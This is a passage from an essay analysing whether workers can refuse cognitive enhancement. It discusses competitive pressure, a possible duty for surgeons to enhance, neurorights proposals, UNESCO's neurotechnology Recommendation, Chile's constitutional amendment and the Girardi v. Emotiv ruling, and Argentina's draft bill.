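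People who could safely enhance but object on principle would get neither compensation nor protection against competitive pressure, just as someone who merely dislikes offices has no right to work from home. The right to bodily integrity would still protect them from most employer requirements to enhance, because it doesn't depend on having a medical reason. He also hopes employers will accommodate them out of goodwill.

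This argument has some merit. A worker who objects to enhancement can avoid the loss by changing her mind, while a woman with a heart condition can't. If reluctance alone earned compensation, almost anyone could claim it, and enhanced workers would end up paying for other people's preferences.

But many workers would not fit on either side of this line. A healthy worker might decline a drug because nobody has followed its users for 20 years. Her reason concerns her health, yet no doctor can certify that she is at special risk. If the drug later turns out to be harmful, she will have lost promotions for avoiding a real danger. Workers would also have to disclose their medical histories, and some would be tempted to invent a condition. Erler expects people to fake symptoms to get enhancers, and they could fake them just as easily to avoid enhancers. Existing law draws the line elsewhere, since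 Title VII protects healthy workers who object on religious grounds.

### The case against a new normal

In *Put down the smart drugs*, the philosopher Nicole Vincent and her co-author Emma Jane argue that only doubts about safety and effectiveness currently keep enhancement from becoming an expectation. Once those doubts are gone, they say, people who refuse will have to justify themselves. They therefore urge people to hold back even from enhancers that work and do no harm.

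Some classical musicians already feel pressure to take a drug that helps them perform. In the late 1970s, a few began taking beta blockers, heart drugs that also stop trembling hands and lips. The Sydney pianist Simon Tedeschi has written that a significant portion of concert musicians now use them or feel pressure to. The pressure arose without anyone planning it, as players who didn't suffer badly from nerves began to wonder whether they could keep up without the drug. One pianist's account can't establish how common the practice is, but it clearly describes competitive pressure.

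Their other example concerns cabin crew on Jetstar flights, who complained that their employer, a company in Bangkok, increasingly expected them to work 20-hour shifts. The crew feared they would be too tired to cope with an emergency. Vincent and Jane worry that a safe wakefulness drug would let such an employer make taking it a condition of the job and avoid hiring more staff.

Erler could agree with Vincent and Jane about the cabin crew, because that would be an employer requirement and probably an oppressive one. They disagree more clearly about the musicians. If beta blockers are safe for healthy players and audiences hear better concerts, Erler would see nothing wrong with the pressure. Vincent and Jane think that losing the choice matters in itself, but they don't show that it matters more than the better concerts. Their stronger point is that once a drug is normal, few people will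 remember that refusing it used to need no excuse, and a legislature will find it harder to restore the choice than to have kept it in the first place.

Voluntary restraint is unlikely to keep it. Each musician would be tempted to enhance, as Ana and Bea were, and Erler doubts that enough people would refrain. Vincent and Jane also call for "intelligent regulation", but don't say what it should contain.

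The bioethicist Jacob Appel argues in *When the boss turns pusher* (2008) that legislators should leave people free to enhance themselves but protect those who decline from discrimination by employers and insurers. According to the Maclean's article *Will employers pressure staff to take brain boosters?*, he expects employers to make enhancement a condition of jobs and promotions, and thinks ordinary workers won't have the money to resist. Lack of money is a better reason for a law than the loss of choice alone, because it explains why workers can't protect themselves by bargaining.

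However, the freedom he defends produces competitive pressure. Maclean's interviewed Jeremy Cole, an operations manager at a Denver aviation company who took modafinil though he had no sleep disorder. Nobody is reported to have made him take it. He justified it by saying that in a competitive world "it's either sink or swim". If the drug works, his choice makes it harder for his colleagues to abstain. A law against discrimination would protect them if the company punished them for refusing. But if the company promoted Cole for doing better work, the law could protect them only by forbidding the company to reward good work, and Erler's objection is strongest in that case.

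### Must a tired surgeon take the pill?

In a few jobs, refusing enhancement could lead to other people's deaths. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, quote a report by Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences and others. It suggested that surgeons and air traffic controllers might come to have a moral obligation to enhance, or that the public might demand it. Erler allows that it might even be acceptable for employers to require enhancement when lives are at risk.

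*How cognitive enhancement can change our duties* (Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent, 2014) makes the most careful case for a duty to enhance. When surgeons first cleaned their hands with carbolic acid, nobody knew how well it worked, and nobody had to use it. Once it was known to work and was cheap, surgeons could no longer refuse. Carbolic acid stays on the skin, but society also expects drivers with epilepsy or diabetes to take medicines that affect the brain, partly to avoid injuring others. In 2009, Queensland Health, an Australian state health authority, suggested that tired medical staff could take up to 400 mg of caffeine, about five or six cups of coffee. It preferred caffeine to modafinil because caffeine was cheaper and easier to get, so the advice might change if prices and availability did.

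The proposed duty for surgeons to take an enhancing drug is narrow. It would apply in emergencies, if the drug had proved safe and effective and the surgeon could neither nap nor hand over to a rested colleague. Lay people reportedly seem to oppose any obligation to enhance at present.

The comparison with drivers leaves out where the danger comes from. A driver's epilepsy is nobody's fault, and medication may be the only way to make her safe, but a surgeon is often tired because of the hours her hospital assigned her, which it can change.

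Goold and Maslen (2014), in *Must the surgeon take the pill?*, conclude that a court is highly unlikely to find a surgeon who makes a mistake through fatigue negligent for not having taken modafinil. According to the summary in *Prefrontal electrical stimulation in non-depressed reduces levels of reported negative affects*, they reason that English law strongly presumes a right to bodily integrity and treats harmful omissions less seriously than harmful acts. They also doubt how well current enhancers work and how safe they are.

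In English courts, a patient would also normally have to prove that the drug would more likely than not have prevented the harm. *Obliging Surgeons to Enhance*, another 2014 paper by the same authors, argues that this would be extremely difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 patients suffer a complication when the surgeon is rested and 30 when she is exhausted, and that modafinil would remove half of the difference. The drug would then have spared five of the 30 patients harmed by exhausted surgeons, so each of the 30 can show only a one-in-six chance that it would have prevented the harm. Even a perfect drug would have spared only ten. Without evidence about the particular operation, a patient could win only if fatigue more than doubled the risk.

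These obstacles depend partly on facts that could change. According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, Goold and Maslen accept that if effective and fairly safe enhancers existed, surgeons might have a duty to take them in some emergencies. Hospitals may also expect staff to take enhancers before any court recognises such a duty. Staff often feel obliged to do things that no law requires, such as working very long hours, and a surgeon whose colleagues all take a tablet before a night operation may feel obliged to take one too.

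The best reply to the case for a duty to enhance is that hospitals should shorten shifts first. Shorter shifts protect every patient, including those whose surgeon responds badly to modafinil, without putting anything into the surgeon's body. In a sudden disaster, when no rested colleague is within reach, shorter shifts are not an option, and a surgeon who has tried the drug before and tolerates it has a strong moral reason to take it. But a hospital that employs too few surgeons will lack rested ones every week. If a court accepted understaffing as an emergency, the hospital could save money by employing fewer surgeons and leave those it had with a duty to medicate themselves.

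## Neurorights proposals and the right to refuse

A surgeon who wanted to resist such a duty would need a right that her hospital couldn't override by citing its staffing needs. Neurorights, which are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology, might provide one. Neurotechnology means devices and procedures that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system. Most of the proposals respond to fears that governments and companies will read or manipulate minds, so each right has to be examined separately to see whether it would help a worker who declines an enhancement.

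### From cognitive liberty to two lists

In the early 2000s Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia argued that cognitive liberty, or control over one's own mind, is a fundamental right. *On Neurorights* (Ienca, 2021) recounts that Boire started from the ethics of mind reading and Sententia from the debate about cognitive enhancement. Sententia was mainly concerned with the state, and she thought the First Amendment forbids it from manipulating citizens' minds by force. In the 2010s the American legal scholar Nita Farahany extended the idea to the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which limit searches and forced self-incrimination. All three amendments restrain the government, not private employers.

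The German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz divided cognitive liberty into a right to use neurotechnology to change one's own mind and a right not to be subjected to it by coercion or without consent. In a competitive workplace, these rights conflict. If Ana takes an enhancement to win a promotion, she exercises the first right, but her choice puts Bea at a disadvantage if Bea refuses to take one. Bea can appeal to the second right, but Ana hasn't coerced her or used neurotechnology on her.

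In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) focused on cognitive liberty as the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, and added rights to mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. About half a year later, 25 researchers led by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering called in *Nature* for new clauses in international treaties. They named four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias.

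Yuste's advocacy led to the Neurorights Initiative at Columbia University and influenced Chile's constitutional amendment. The Neurorights Foundation now promotes five rights. According to *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection*, they concern personal identity, free will, mental privacy, bias, and fair access to mental augmentation. Only mental privacy appears under the same name on both lists.

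### What each right would do for a worker who refuses

Human rights treaties bind states, as do the constitutional rights that the Houston nurses invoked, so a neuroright would bind a private employer only if a legislature or a court extended it to private employment.

Cognitive liberty would then be the most useful right against an employer requirement, because it is the only one on either list that explicitly concerns refusal. But Ienca and Andorno's narrow version covers only coercive uses. A court would have to decide whether making workers choose between wearing a headset and losing their jobs is coercion, and Judge Hughes thought a similar choice about a vaccine was not coercion. On most accounts of coercion, the right does not protect workers from competitive pressure, because nobody is coercing them.

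Mental privacy protects people from others collecting or using their brain data without consent. It would help a worker refuse a headset that scores her attention, but not a stimulant or a device that delivers a current and records nothing. Competition could also weaken this protection. If her colleagues volunteered their attention scores to impress the manager, she might look as if she had something to hide, although nobody had violated her privacy.

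The protection workers would get from a right to mental integrity depends on which definition a court adopts. Ienca and Andorno define it as protection from illicit and harmful manipulation of mental activity, which would support a worker who refused a dangerous implant but hardly one who refused a safe implant. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza's definition, which Ienca compares with theirs, doesn't require harm. It bars anyone from reading, spreading or altering a person's mental states without her consent in order to condition her. An employer could answer a claim under this definition with a signed consent form, and the court would again have to decide whether a worker who needs her job can freely consent.

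The right to psychological continuity protects a person's identity and the continuity of her mental life from alterations by third parties without her consent. Modafinil makes a tired controller more alert without turning her into someone else, so this right matters mainly for drastic enhancements, such as Erler's "workaholic pill". Even then, it doesn't protect a worker who refuses the pill from losing promotions to colleagues who consented to take it.

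A right that nobody could waive would close this gap. Nogueira de Sá Rosas de Castro (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Neuroenhanced*, argues for an "inalienable and non-renounceable" right to psychological continuity. If such a right barred everyone from taking the workaholic pill, nobody would have to compete with people who took it. It would work like a helmet rule in hockey, and would also restrict people who were willing to take the risk.

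The Initiative's right to personal identity may have a similar effect. It would set boundaries to stop technology from disrupting people's sense of self, for example by connecting them to digital networks. Read literally, this could forbid merging with machines even for people who want to. In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) asks whether that would still be a right or would have become a duty. A duty would help a worker who doesn't want an implant more, since her rivals couldn't have one either, but the wording is so loose that a court might find it forbids nothing.

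The Initiative defines free will as ultimate control over one's own decisions, "without unknown manipulation from external neurotechnologies". This would cover a headset sold as a fatigue monitor that secretly stimulated the wearer to keep her working. It may not cover an employer who openly demands an implant, because that employer isn't manipulating anyone in secret.

A right to protection from bias would help an unenhanced applicant if hiring software was trained on the brain data of enhanced staff and misjudged everyone else. If the software correctly predicted that she would sell less than enhanced applicants, her complaint would be about having to compete with them, and calling the prediction biased wouldn't change that.

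| Right | Against an employer requirement | Against competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty (right to refuse) | Yes, if the demand counts as coercion | No |
| Mental privacy | Only if the device collects brain data | No |
| Mental integrity | Yes, if the enhancement is harmful or her consent is invalid | No |
| Psychological continuity | Only for drastic changes without valid consent | Only if nobody can waive it |
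| Personal identity | Perhaps, for implants that connect her to a network | Only if it also binds people who want to merge |
| Free will | Only if the manipulation is secret | No |
| Protection from bias | Only if software misjudges her | No |
| Fair access to augmentation | No | May increase it |

### Fair access and the price of refusing

Unlike the other rights, fair access to mental augmentation helps people enhance. The Initiative wants national and international guidelines that guarantee all citizens equal access. Cheaper enhancement can change the outcome when Ana and Bea compete for a promotion worth 10.

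Suppose two workers have equal chances at a promotion worth 10. An enhancement would guarantee the promotion to a worker who used it alone, but it wouldn't make either of them more productive. It costs 4 to buy, and its side effects do harm equivalent to another 2. Neither worker enhances, because doing so alone would leave her with 10 − 6 = 4, less than the 5 she can expect without it. If the government pays for the enhancement to make access fair, only the side effects remain, so both workers enhance. Their chances are still equal, and each can now expect 5 − 2 = 3, which is less than the 5 she could expect before the subsidy.

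The defence of fair access is that unequal access is worse, and a small change to the example shows when this is true. Suppose Ana is rich enough not to notice the price, so her cost is 2 while Bea's is still 6. Ana enhances and gets 8. Bea gets nothing, since an even chance of a promotion worth 10 doesn't justify a cost of 6. If the government makes the enhancement free, both take it and both get 3. Bea feels more pressure to enhance, but she is better off. Without the subsidy, she would have stayed unenhanced because she was poor, and Ana's money would have secured her the promotion. If the enhancement also brought each of them a productive gain of 3, free access would leave both with 6, before counting the cost to taxpayers.

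This defence compares equal access only with unequal access, so it doesn't show that equal access is better than a ban, under which Ana and Bea would get 5 each. Equal access also doesn't help a worker who wouldn't take the enhancement at any price. If Bea's heart condition makes even a free drug too risky, the subsidy gives her nothing and may increase the number of enhanced workers she competes with.

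*A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* treats equal access as the positive side of cognitive liberty, alongside the right to refuse. A legislature could grant both by paying for enhancement for people who want it and forbidding employers to penalise people who don't. That would settle the conflict where employers require enhancement, but workers who refuse would still face competitive pressure because their subsidised rivals would perform better.

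Bublitz asks whether the right guarantees access or only equal access. A government that banned an enhancer for everyone would respect a right to equal access but violate a right to be provided with the enhancer. Bublitz also points out that human rights limit what a democratic majority may decide, and that access to augmentation could profoundly change competitive job markets. If a constitution guaranteed augmentation, a legislature might have no power to stop a harmful race among workers to outdo each other through enhancement, even if all the workers wanted it stopped.

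### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. *Mind over machine* (Lennon, 2025) describes it as non-binding guidance for states' own policies. A worker therefore can't sue her employer for breaching it. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* suggests that it could still serve as persuasive authority under existing laws, and notes that UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the European Union's AI Act.

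The text went through several versions. According to Feinholz's *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2026), a group of 24 experts first met in April 2024, UNESCO sent governments a draft that September, and an intergovernmental meeting followed in May 2025. The Canadian, German and British national commissions for UNESCO published a summary of the adopted text in January 2026.

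UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) would have let employees opt out "without facing any negative consequences or discrimination". That wording goes further than the US Air Force's promise not to punish pilots who declined Dexedrine, because being grounded is a negative consequence even if it isn't a punishment. The draft left some doubt about bonuses, because its workplace rules didn't ban incentives, while its rules for schools prohibited both "undue incentives" and academic penalties.

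The national commissions' summary of paragraph 124 says that workplace use must be strictly voluntary. Each worker must actively opt in after giving prior, free and informed consent, and may opt out at any time. The summary doesn't mention the ban on negative consequences, though it lists discrimination against people who refuse among the dangers. The summary is short and may have left the ban out, so it doesn't settle whether the protection survived. The protection matters a great deal because a worker gains little from a right to take off a headset if her manager may then give her the worst shifts.

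Protection against coercion seems to have grown between versions. In the 2024 draft, the specific safeguard against "implicit and explicit coercion" covered children and adolescents. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes the May 2025 version, which extended the safeguard to everyone and stressed the right to refuse where there is an imbalance of power. The national commissions report that the adopted text prohibits both kinds of coercion, and they cite paragraph 45 on making decisions free from either. They describe peer pressure at school as implicit coercion. If peer pressure at work counts too, the safeguard could apply to a night crew whose members all wear a stimulation headset although no manager has asked them to. Most philosophers wouldn't call that coercion, and a national law that used the same wording would need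 to specify who must do what to prevent such pressure.

The 2024 draft also called for special care over freedom of thought where refusing neurotechnology "could lead to competitive disadvantage". The national commissions' summary contains no such phrase. On enhancement, the commissions report that paragraph 156 asks states to ensure that their laws don't worsen social inequalities, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. Inside Privacy reports something much stronger, that states should prohibit "any direct or indirect pressure" on individuals to use neurotechnological enhancement.

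If Inside Privacy's account is right, UNESCO asks for more than either list of neurorights contains. A state could act on part of this by forbidding managers to hint at enhancement or pay extra for it. But the pressure on Bea comes from Ana's better results, and the state can remove that pressure only by keeping the enhancer from Ana or stopping the firm from rewarding good work.

Paragraph 124 also calls for prior consultation and "co-decision" with workers and their collectives, which the labour chapter of the 2024 draft didn't include. Co-decision would help Ana and Bea, since neither can rely on the other's private promise to abstain. A staff agreement to keep stimulation headsets out of the office would bind them both, but it couldn't bind a rival firm. The staff might also vote to bring the headsets in, and a reluctant minority would then need the individual opt-in. If employees bought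 their own headsets and used them at home, co-decision wouldn't apply, because the employer wouldn't be deploying anything.

The Recommendation also restricts why an employer may introduce neurotechnology. According to the national commissions, the purpose must be to promote workers' health, well-being, privacy and safety. An employer of air traffic controllers could argue that an alertness device makes work safer, but a bank would find it harder to justify a device meant to make its analysts faster.

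All these rules concern neurotechnology, but the controller in the first example was offered a pill. The 2024 draft defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures, including hardware and software. Its examples include the infusion of drugs that act on the nervous system, but not pills. The national commissions also refer to devices, systems and procedures. The controller could probably cite the Recommendation if her manager offered her a headset, but not if he offered her modafinil, even though there is better evidence for modafinil than for headsets.

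### Does the law need new rights?

Bublitz, who had championed cognitive liberty, thinks that legislatures should not adopt the list of five rights and that lobbying for it should stop. He judges the list by criteria that the human rights scholar Philip Alston proposed in 1984. Under these criteria, a new human right should, among other things, reflect a fundamentally important value, be able to win broad international agreement, add something to existing rights, and be precise enough to show who owes what to whom.

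He argues that personal identity and free will are too imprecise to be rights. "Identity" can mean being the same person over time, having a certain character or belonging to a group, and philosophers have argued about free will for centuries. Mental privacy is clearer, but the general right to privacy already implies it. People across cultures disagree too deeply about enhancement to support an international right of access to it. He also worries about rights inflation, because human rights may lose their force if every legitimate concern becomes one. *Neurorights in the Constitution* similarly argues that a society can value something without making it a right.

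The Initiative argues that hardly anyone could have imagined neurotechnology in 1948, when the Universal Declaration of Human Rights was adopted. Bublitz replies that lawmakers write rights in general terms to cover cases nobody foresaw. This is convincing, and some existing rights might help a worker who refuses enhancement. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects physical and mental integrity. Freedom of thought could offer stronger protection, because the UN Human Rights Committee allows no exceptions to it. If a court accepted that compulsory enhancement interferes with freedom of thought, an employer couldn't justify requiring it, even for safety. Courts may be reluctant to accept this, since it would also protect a surgeon who refused a wakefulness drug in a disaster.

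Ienca and Andorno answer the charge of rights inflation by arguing that cognitive liberty underlies all other liberties and so can't be reduced to any of them. But even if it is fundamental, courts could still interpret freedom of thought to include it. Their case for mental privacy is stronger. A person can decide what to write in an email, but she can't filter her brain signals in the same way, and a device might record them without her knowledge. Bublitz accepts that separating a specific right from a general one can be useful, but he wants compelling reasons for it.

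The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Ienca and Andorno say that their four rights meet Alston's criteria, while Bublitz applied the criteria to the other list. In his 2021 paper, Ienca recommends treating neurorights by default as updated readings of existing rights, and recognising a new one only if it passes a test of need. *Neurorights*, a comparison of legal reforms in the global South, reports that some scholars have also come to see neurorights as reconceptualised human rights.

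Bublitz doubts that the proposed rights would change the result of any actual case. The Willow Island case supports that doubt, because the women there already had the right to refuse surgery, but no rule stopped the company from making surgery a condition of their jobs. An abstract right to mental integrity would leave an employee facing an implant in much the same position until a legislature specified which demands and which forms of retaliation are prohibited. Bublitz observes that the five-right list omits the workplace, and he asks for detailed rules instead of new declarations. Idaho's Medical Freedom Act is such a rule, and it covers both drugs and devices, though with wide exceptions.

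## Chile's constitutional amendment

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. It left the detailed rules to a later law, which Congress had still not passed in April 2026. Bublitz recommends the opposite order. Without that law, a Chilean worker who refuses a brain-stimulation headset has to rely on one new paragraph of the constitution, a Supreme Court ruling about a device that a former senator bought online, and the ordinary Labour Code.

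### From a ban to a principle

According to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), Senator Guido Girardi, a doctor, began working on the idea with Rafael Yuste in 2019. On 7 October 2020, Girardi and four other senators, from both government and opposition parties, proposed an amendment. Their motion appears in the law's legislative history, *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024). The senators cited Neuralink's recent demonstration with a pig and endorsed Yuste's five rights, including fair access to enhancement. They asked who would be able to increase their mental capacity, and how society would handle the inequality if technology made some people more intelligent. They also mentioned work, but in connection with biased software that selects staff.

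The draft amendment would have forbidden any "authority or individual" to use technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's physical and mental integrity without due consent. This was promising for workers who refuse enhancement because it applied to private individuals as well as the state, and the word "increase" seems to extend the ban to improvements as well as harm. Its weak point was consent, because a later law would have had to decide whether a worker's signature counts as consent when they need the job.

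The Senate approved the proposal in principle that December, with 37 votes in favor and none against. Senator Francisco Huenchumilla voted for it but said the constitution already protected mental integrity, and he asked the committee to hear professors of constitutional law. Senator José Miguel Insulza first abstained because he had similar doubts, then changed his vote when Huenchumilla supported the proposal.

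Three rival texts followed in January 2021. President Sebastián Piñera's version kept only a general principle that scientific progress must respect life and integrity. Senator Juan Antonio Coloma wanted to protect identity and freedom against medical interventions of any kind. Girardi's version, which went furthest, would have created a right to "cerebral inviolability" and allowed others to access, record or intervene in neural activity only in cases set out by law and with the person's consent. Read strictly, this would have barred employers from requiring staff to use stimulation headsets, or supplying them to willing staff, until the legislature authorised it.

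The government and the senators' advisers merged the three texts. Diego Izquierdo, the science minister's chief of staff, explained that they wanted a general rule that would not disturb the existing guarantees. The merged text dropped the ban on individuals and any mention of consent. The Senate passed it by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle by 143 to none with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues worry that this near-unanimity may mean few legislators examined what the wording would do.

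### What the new paragraph protects and what it postpones

Chile's president signed the final text of the amendment, *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), on 14 October, and the Diario Oficial de la República de Chile published it on 25 October. It adds two sentences to the end of Article 19 No. 1, the part of the constitution that guarantees life and physical and mental integrity.

The first sentence begins by placing scientific and technological development "at the service of people". It is hard to say what would violate this principle. A mining company could argue that a headset that keeps its drivers alert serves people. But the phrase has one advantage for workers: it isn't limited to neurotechnology. Lorena Donoso, a law professor at the University of Chile, told the committee that she valued this neutrality. A controller whose manager offered her modafinil could therefore cite the Chilean paragraph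 more easily than UNESCO's Recommendation, which concerns devices and procedures.

The same sentence requires that development respect life and "physical and mental integrity". A court can apply this requirement immediately, but it could already apply the older right in the first paragraph of No. 1.

The amendment's second sentence requires a law to regulate the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using science and technology on people. The word "restrictions", which was missing from an earlier draft of the compromise, gives Congress a clear basis for banning some uses outright. Congress could ban compulsory headsets at work, for example, but the amendment doesn't require it to.

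The paragraph's famous final clause requires the law to "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it". Senators made this duty stricter than in the earlier draft, which required the law only to *tend* towards such protection. But the duty still falls on lawmakers. The paragraph gives nobody an express right to refuse neurotechnology, and it doesn't mention enhancement, employers or discrimination.

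The meaning of "information" is also less clear than it looks. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* argues that the word plainly covers more than the raw electrical signal, but that nobody has settled how far protection extends to the scores and profiles that software calculates from that signal. An employer would have more use for these, such as a score that ranks night-shift workers by attention, than for a recording of brain waves.

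### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi brought the first case to test the amendment. After leaving the Senate, he bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset made by the American company Emotiv, and chose the free version of its software. Only paying customers could export their recordings, so his stayed on Emotiv's servers. He complained that hackers might steal them, that others might trace them to him or sell them, and that Emotiv kept users' brain data for research even after they closed their accounts.

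He used the *recurso de protección*, or protection action, a fast procedure in the courts of appeal for challenging arbitrary or illegal acts against certain constitutional rights. Emotiv answered that he had agreed to detailed terms and could withdraw his consent at any time, and that it had anonymized the research data.

On 24 May 2023 the Santiago Court of Appeals rejected the claim. As Pino Pino recounts in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre "neuroderechos"* (2025), the judges treated the case as a dispute over a sale. They found that Girardi had accepted the terms at each stage and that the dangers he described were hypothetical. They nevertheless ordered Emotiv to erase his data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to.

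The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 9 August 2023. It held that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy by selling the headset without all the necessary authorisations and before the health authority had assessed it. It also found that agreeing to terms as a customer is different from agreeing to take part in research, for which Chilean law requires express consent. The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from his use of the device, and ordered the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

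The point about consent could help employees. A firm that measures its drivers' alertness for safety reasons couldn't assume that they have also agreed to let the manufacturer study their brain data. But Girardi could have returned the headset and lost only some money, so the court had no reason to consider whether consent is free when someone would lose her job for refusing.

Stanford Law School reports that, in the official examination, the health authority found in 2024 that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv sells it for research and personal use and not for diagnosis or treatment. The Insight therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary powers, and a headset that an employer buys to improve concentration probably would too.

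### Was it a data-protection case?

Pino Pino thinks the ruling is historic only because it mentions the new paragraph. The judges called the paragraph a direct mandate of protection but didn't explain what it means, and he sees the case as an ordinary dispute about personal data. Law 19.628, Chile's data-protection statute of 1999, already let people have their data deleted, so Girardi could have asked the company to delete his. Pino Pino adds that courts would normally dismiss a protection action by someone who can't show a concrete injury or threat.

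Belisario and colleagues agree that the court should have relied on data-protection law and the constitutional right to privacy. They also object that it gave the health authority a new task without identifying a legal basis for it. In their view, Girardi, a doctor and an experienced politician, exposed himself to the risk on purpose and staged the case to lend legitimacy to the neurorights bill then before Congress. They may well be right, but people often bring test cases deliberately, and his motive has no bearing on whether the claim was sound.

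Supporters reply that data-protection law doesn't fit brain data. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, point out that it applies only to data that can identify someone. A recording that identifies nobody today may become identifiable once the technology improves or someone combines it with other records. Analysts may also learn things from it that neither the user nor the company expected when the user consented. They add that Emotiv did not explain how its supposedly anonymous data would stay anonymous.

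This is a good argument for a better law, but it does little to support the court's reasoning. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues themselves write that the judges could have classified brain data as sensitive personal data under the existing statute. The lower court had already ordered the deletion while rejecting the constitutional claim. Stanford Law School gives a more modest defence: even if privacy law could have produced the same order, the amendment gives brain data its own constitutional status, which ordinary legislation can't take away.

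The dispute matters for workers because it affects which headsets the ruling covers. If *Girardi v. Emotiv* is about data, then, like a right to mental privacy, it offers little protection against a device that only stimulates the brain.

### The bill that should fill the gaps

The detailed rules are in a separate bill, Boletín 13.828-19, which dates from 2020 and has passed the Senate. In an article accepted in July 2025, Belisario and colleagues wrote that the bill was unlikely to be revived. But a committee of the Chamber of Deputies held hearings on it in April 2026 and scheduled Yuste as one of the experts, according to Stanford Law School, which reports no later step. The bill would still need the Chamber's approval, four and a half years after the amendment required Congress to legislate.

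The bill's central requirement is a strict rule, described by Belisario and colleagues, that a person must give informed and specific consent before anyone uses neurotechnology on her. During the Senate debate on the amendment, Senator Alejandro Guillier said the companion law should give neural data a status like that of organs, so that using the data would require the kind of consent that a transplant does.

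Most of the criticism comes from the medical field. The definition of neurotechnology is so broad that it could include deep brain stimulation and electroconvulsive therapy, and some patients who need such treatments can't consent. A stroke patient may be unconscious, and a paralysed patient who can't speak might need a brain-computer interface to communicate at all, including to consent to the interface itself.

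The bill's broad definition of neurotechnology would also help workers, since it would almost certainly include a stimulation headset. An employer would then need each worker's specific agreement and couldn't rely on a general clause in her contract. But this wouldn't protect her job. If the firm asks properly and dismisses her for refusing, it has used no neurotechnology on her without consent. The bill would have to forbid the dismissal as well. Belisario and colleagues mention no such rule, though they don't go through every article.

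On enhancement, a consent rule leaves willing users alone, so it would do nothing to reduce competitive pressure.

### Argentina's bill and other measures

Argentine deputy Oscar Agost Carreño has drafted a bill with employment provisions that the Chilean texts lack. Under Article 9 of Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (2025), which would prohibit conditional consent, nobody could lose job opportunities, or get worse ones, for refusing to authorise the use of neurotechnology or of their neural data. Article 8 would let people withdraw consent at any time without cost or legal consequences, and Article 10 would require certification before anyone could market neurotechnology for use at work. Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 5,000 times the monthly minimum wage, or closure.

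Article 11 bans predictive profiles based on neural data, explicitly including those used for decisions about staff. Article 6 prohibits people from selling or transferring their neural data, even if they want to. Under consent rules, some workers can volunteer their attention scores, which makes colleagues who keep theirs private look suspicious. Article 6 would protect those colleagues because nobody could hand over scores. It would also prevent a driver with excellent scores from using them to get a safer route or better pay.

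Like UNESCO's Recommendation, the Argentine bill probably doesn't cover tablets. It is also only a proposal.

Other measures in the region are more general. In Mexico, a Senate initiative by Lagunes (2024) would define and recognise rights over the "mental, cerebral and cultural" sides of a person. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament, which can advise its member countries but not legislate for them, has prepared a text on neurorights, Parlatino (2023). It draws on an earlier draft declaration urging members to put such rights into their laws. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added neurorights to its constitution in December 2023. A proposed amendment to Brazil's federal constitution would require scientific and technological development to ensure mental integrity and transparent algorithms but, like Chile's paragraph, doesn't mention work.

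### Dismissed for refusing a headset

Suppose Carla is a night-shift truck dispatcher at a Chilean copper mine. The company tells its dispatchers to wear brain-stimulation headsets to stay alert. Carla refuses, and the company dismisses her.

A worker can bring a protection action against a private employer. Article 20 of the constitution, which creates the action, doesn't limit who may have committed the arbitrary or illegal act, and Emotiv was also a private company. This puts her in a better position than the Houston nurses, who could assert their constitutional rights only against the state. Article 20 also covers all of Article 19 No. 1, which is partly why the senators put the new paragraph there.

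But the action is poorly suited to her case. The company can argue that it never touched her brain, because she refused, and that any threat to her integrity ended when she left. She cannot use the new paragraph to rebut this, because the part about brain activity is an instruction to Congress. Judges may also tell her to take a dispute about dismissal to the labour courts.

Chile's Labour Code has a separate procedure for claims that an employer violated fundamental rights. Article 485 lists the rights it covers, and the only part of Article 19 No. 1 of the constitution on that list is the first paragraph. The 2021 amendment put its words about brain activity in a new last paragraph of No. 1 and didn't change Article 485, so a worker can't base a claim under this procedure directly on those words.

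Carla may not need to rely on the new paragraph, because the first paragraph already contains the right to physical and mental integrity. Under Article 485, an employer violates a right if it uses its powers to limit that right arbitrarily, disproportionately or without sufficient justification. Carla can therefore argue that the company punished her for exercising her right, even though no current ever reached her. If she presents enough evidence to raise a suspicion, the company must explain its reasons and show that they were proportionate. A judge could also use the new paragraph for guidance on how seriously to treat interference with the brain.

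With today's headsets she would have a strong case, because the evidence that stimulation helps healthy people is poor. If a future device prevented collisions between 300-tonne trucks, the company would have a serious justification, and the dispute would then be about whether shorter shifts or more breaks could prevent them as well. If the headset also recorded her brain activity, she could add a claim under the right to privacy, which Article 485 also covers, and *Girardi v. Emotiv* would support her.

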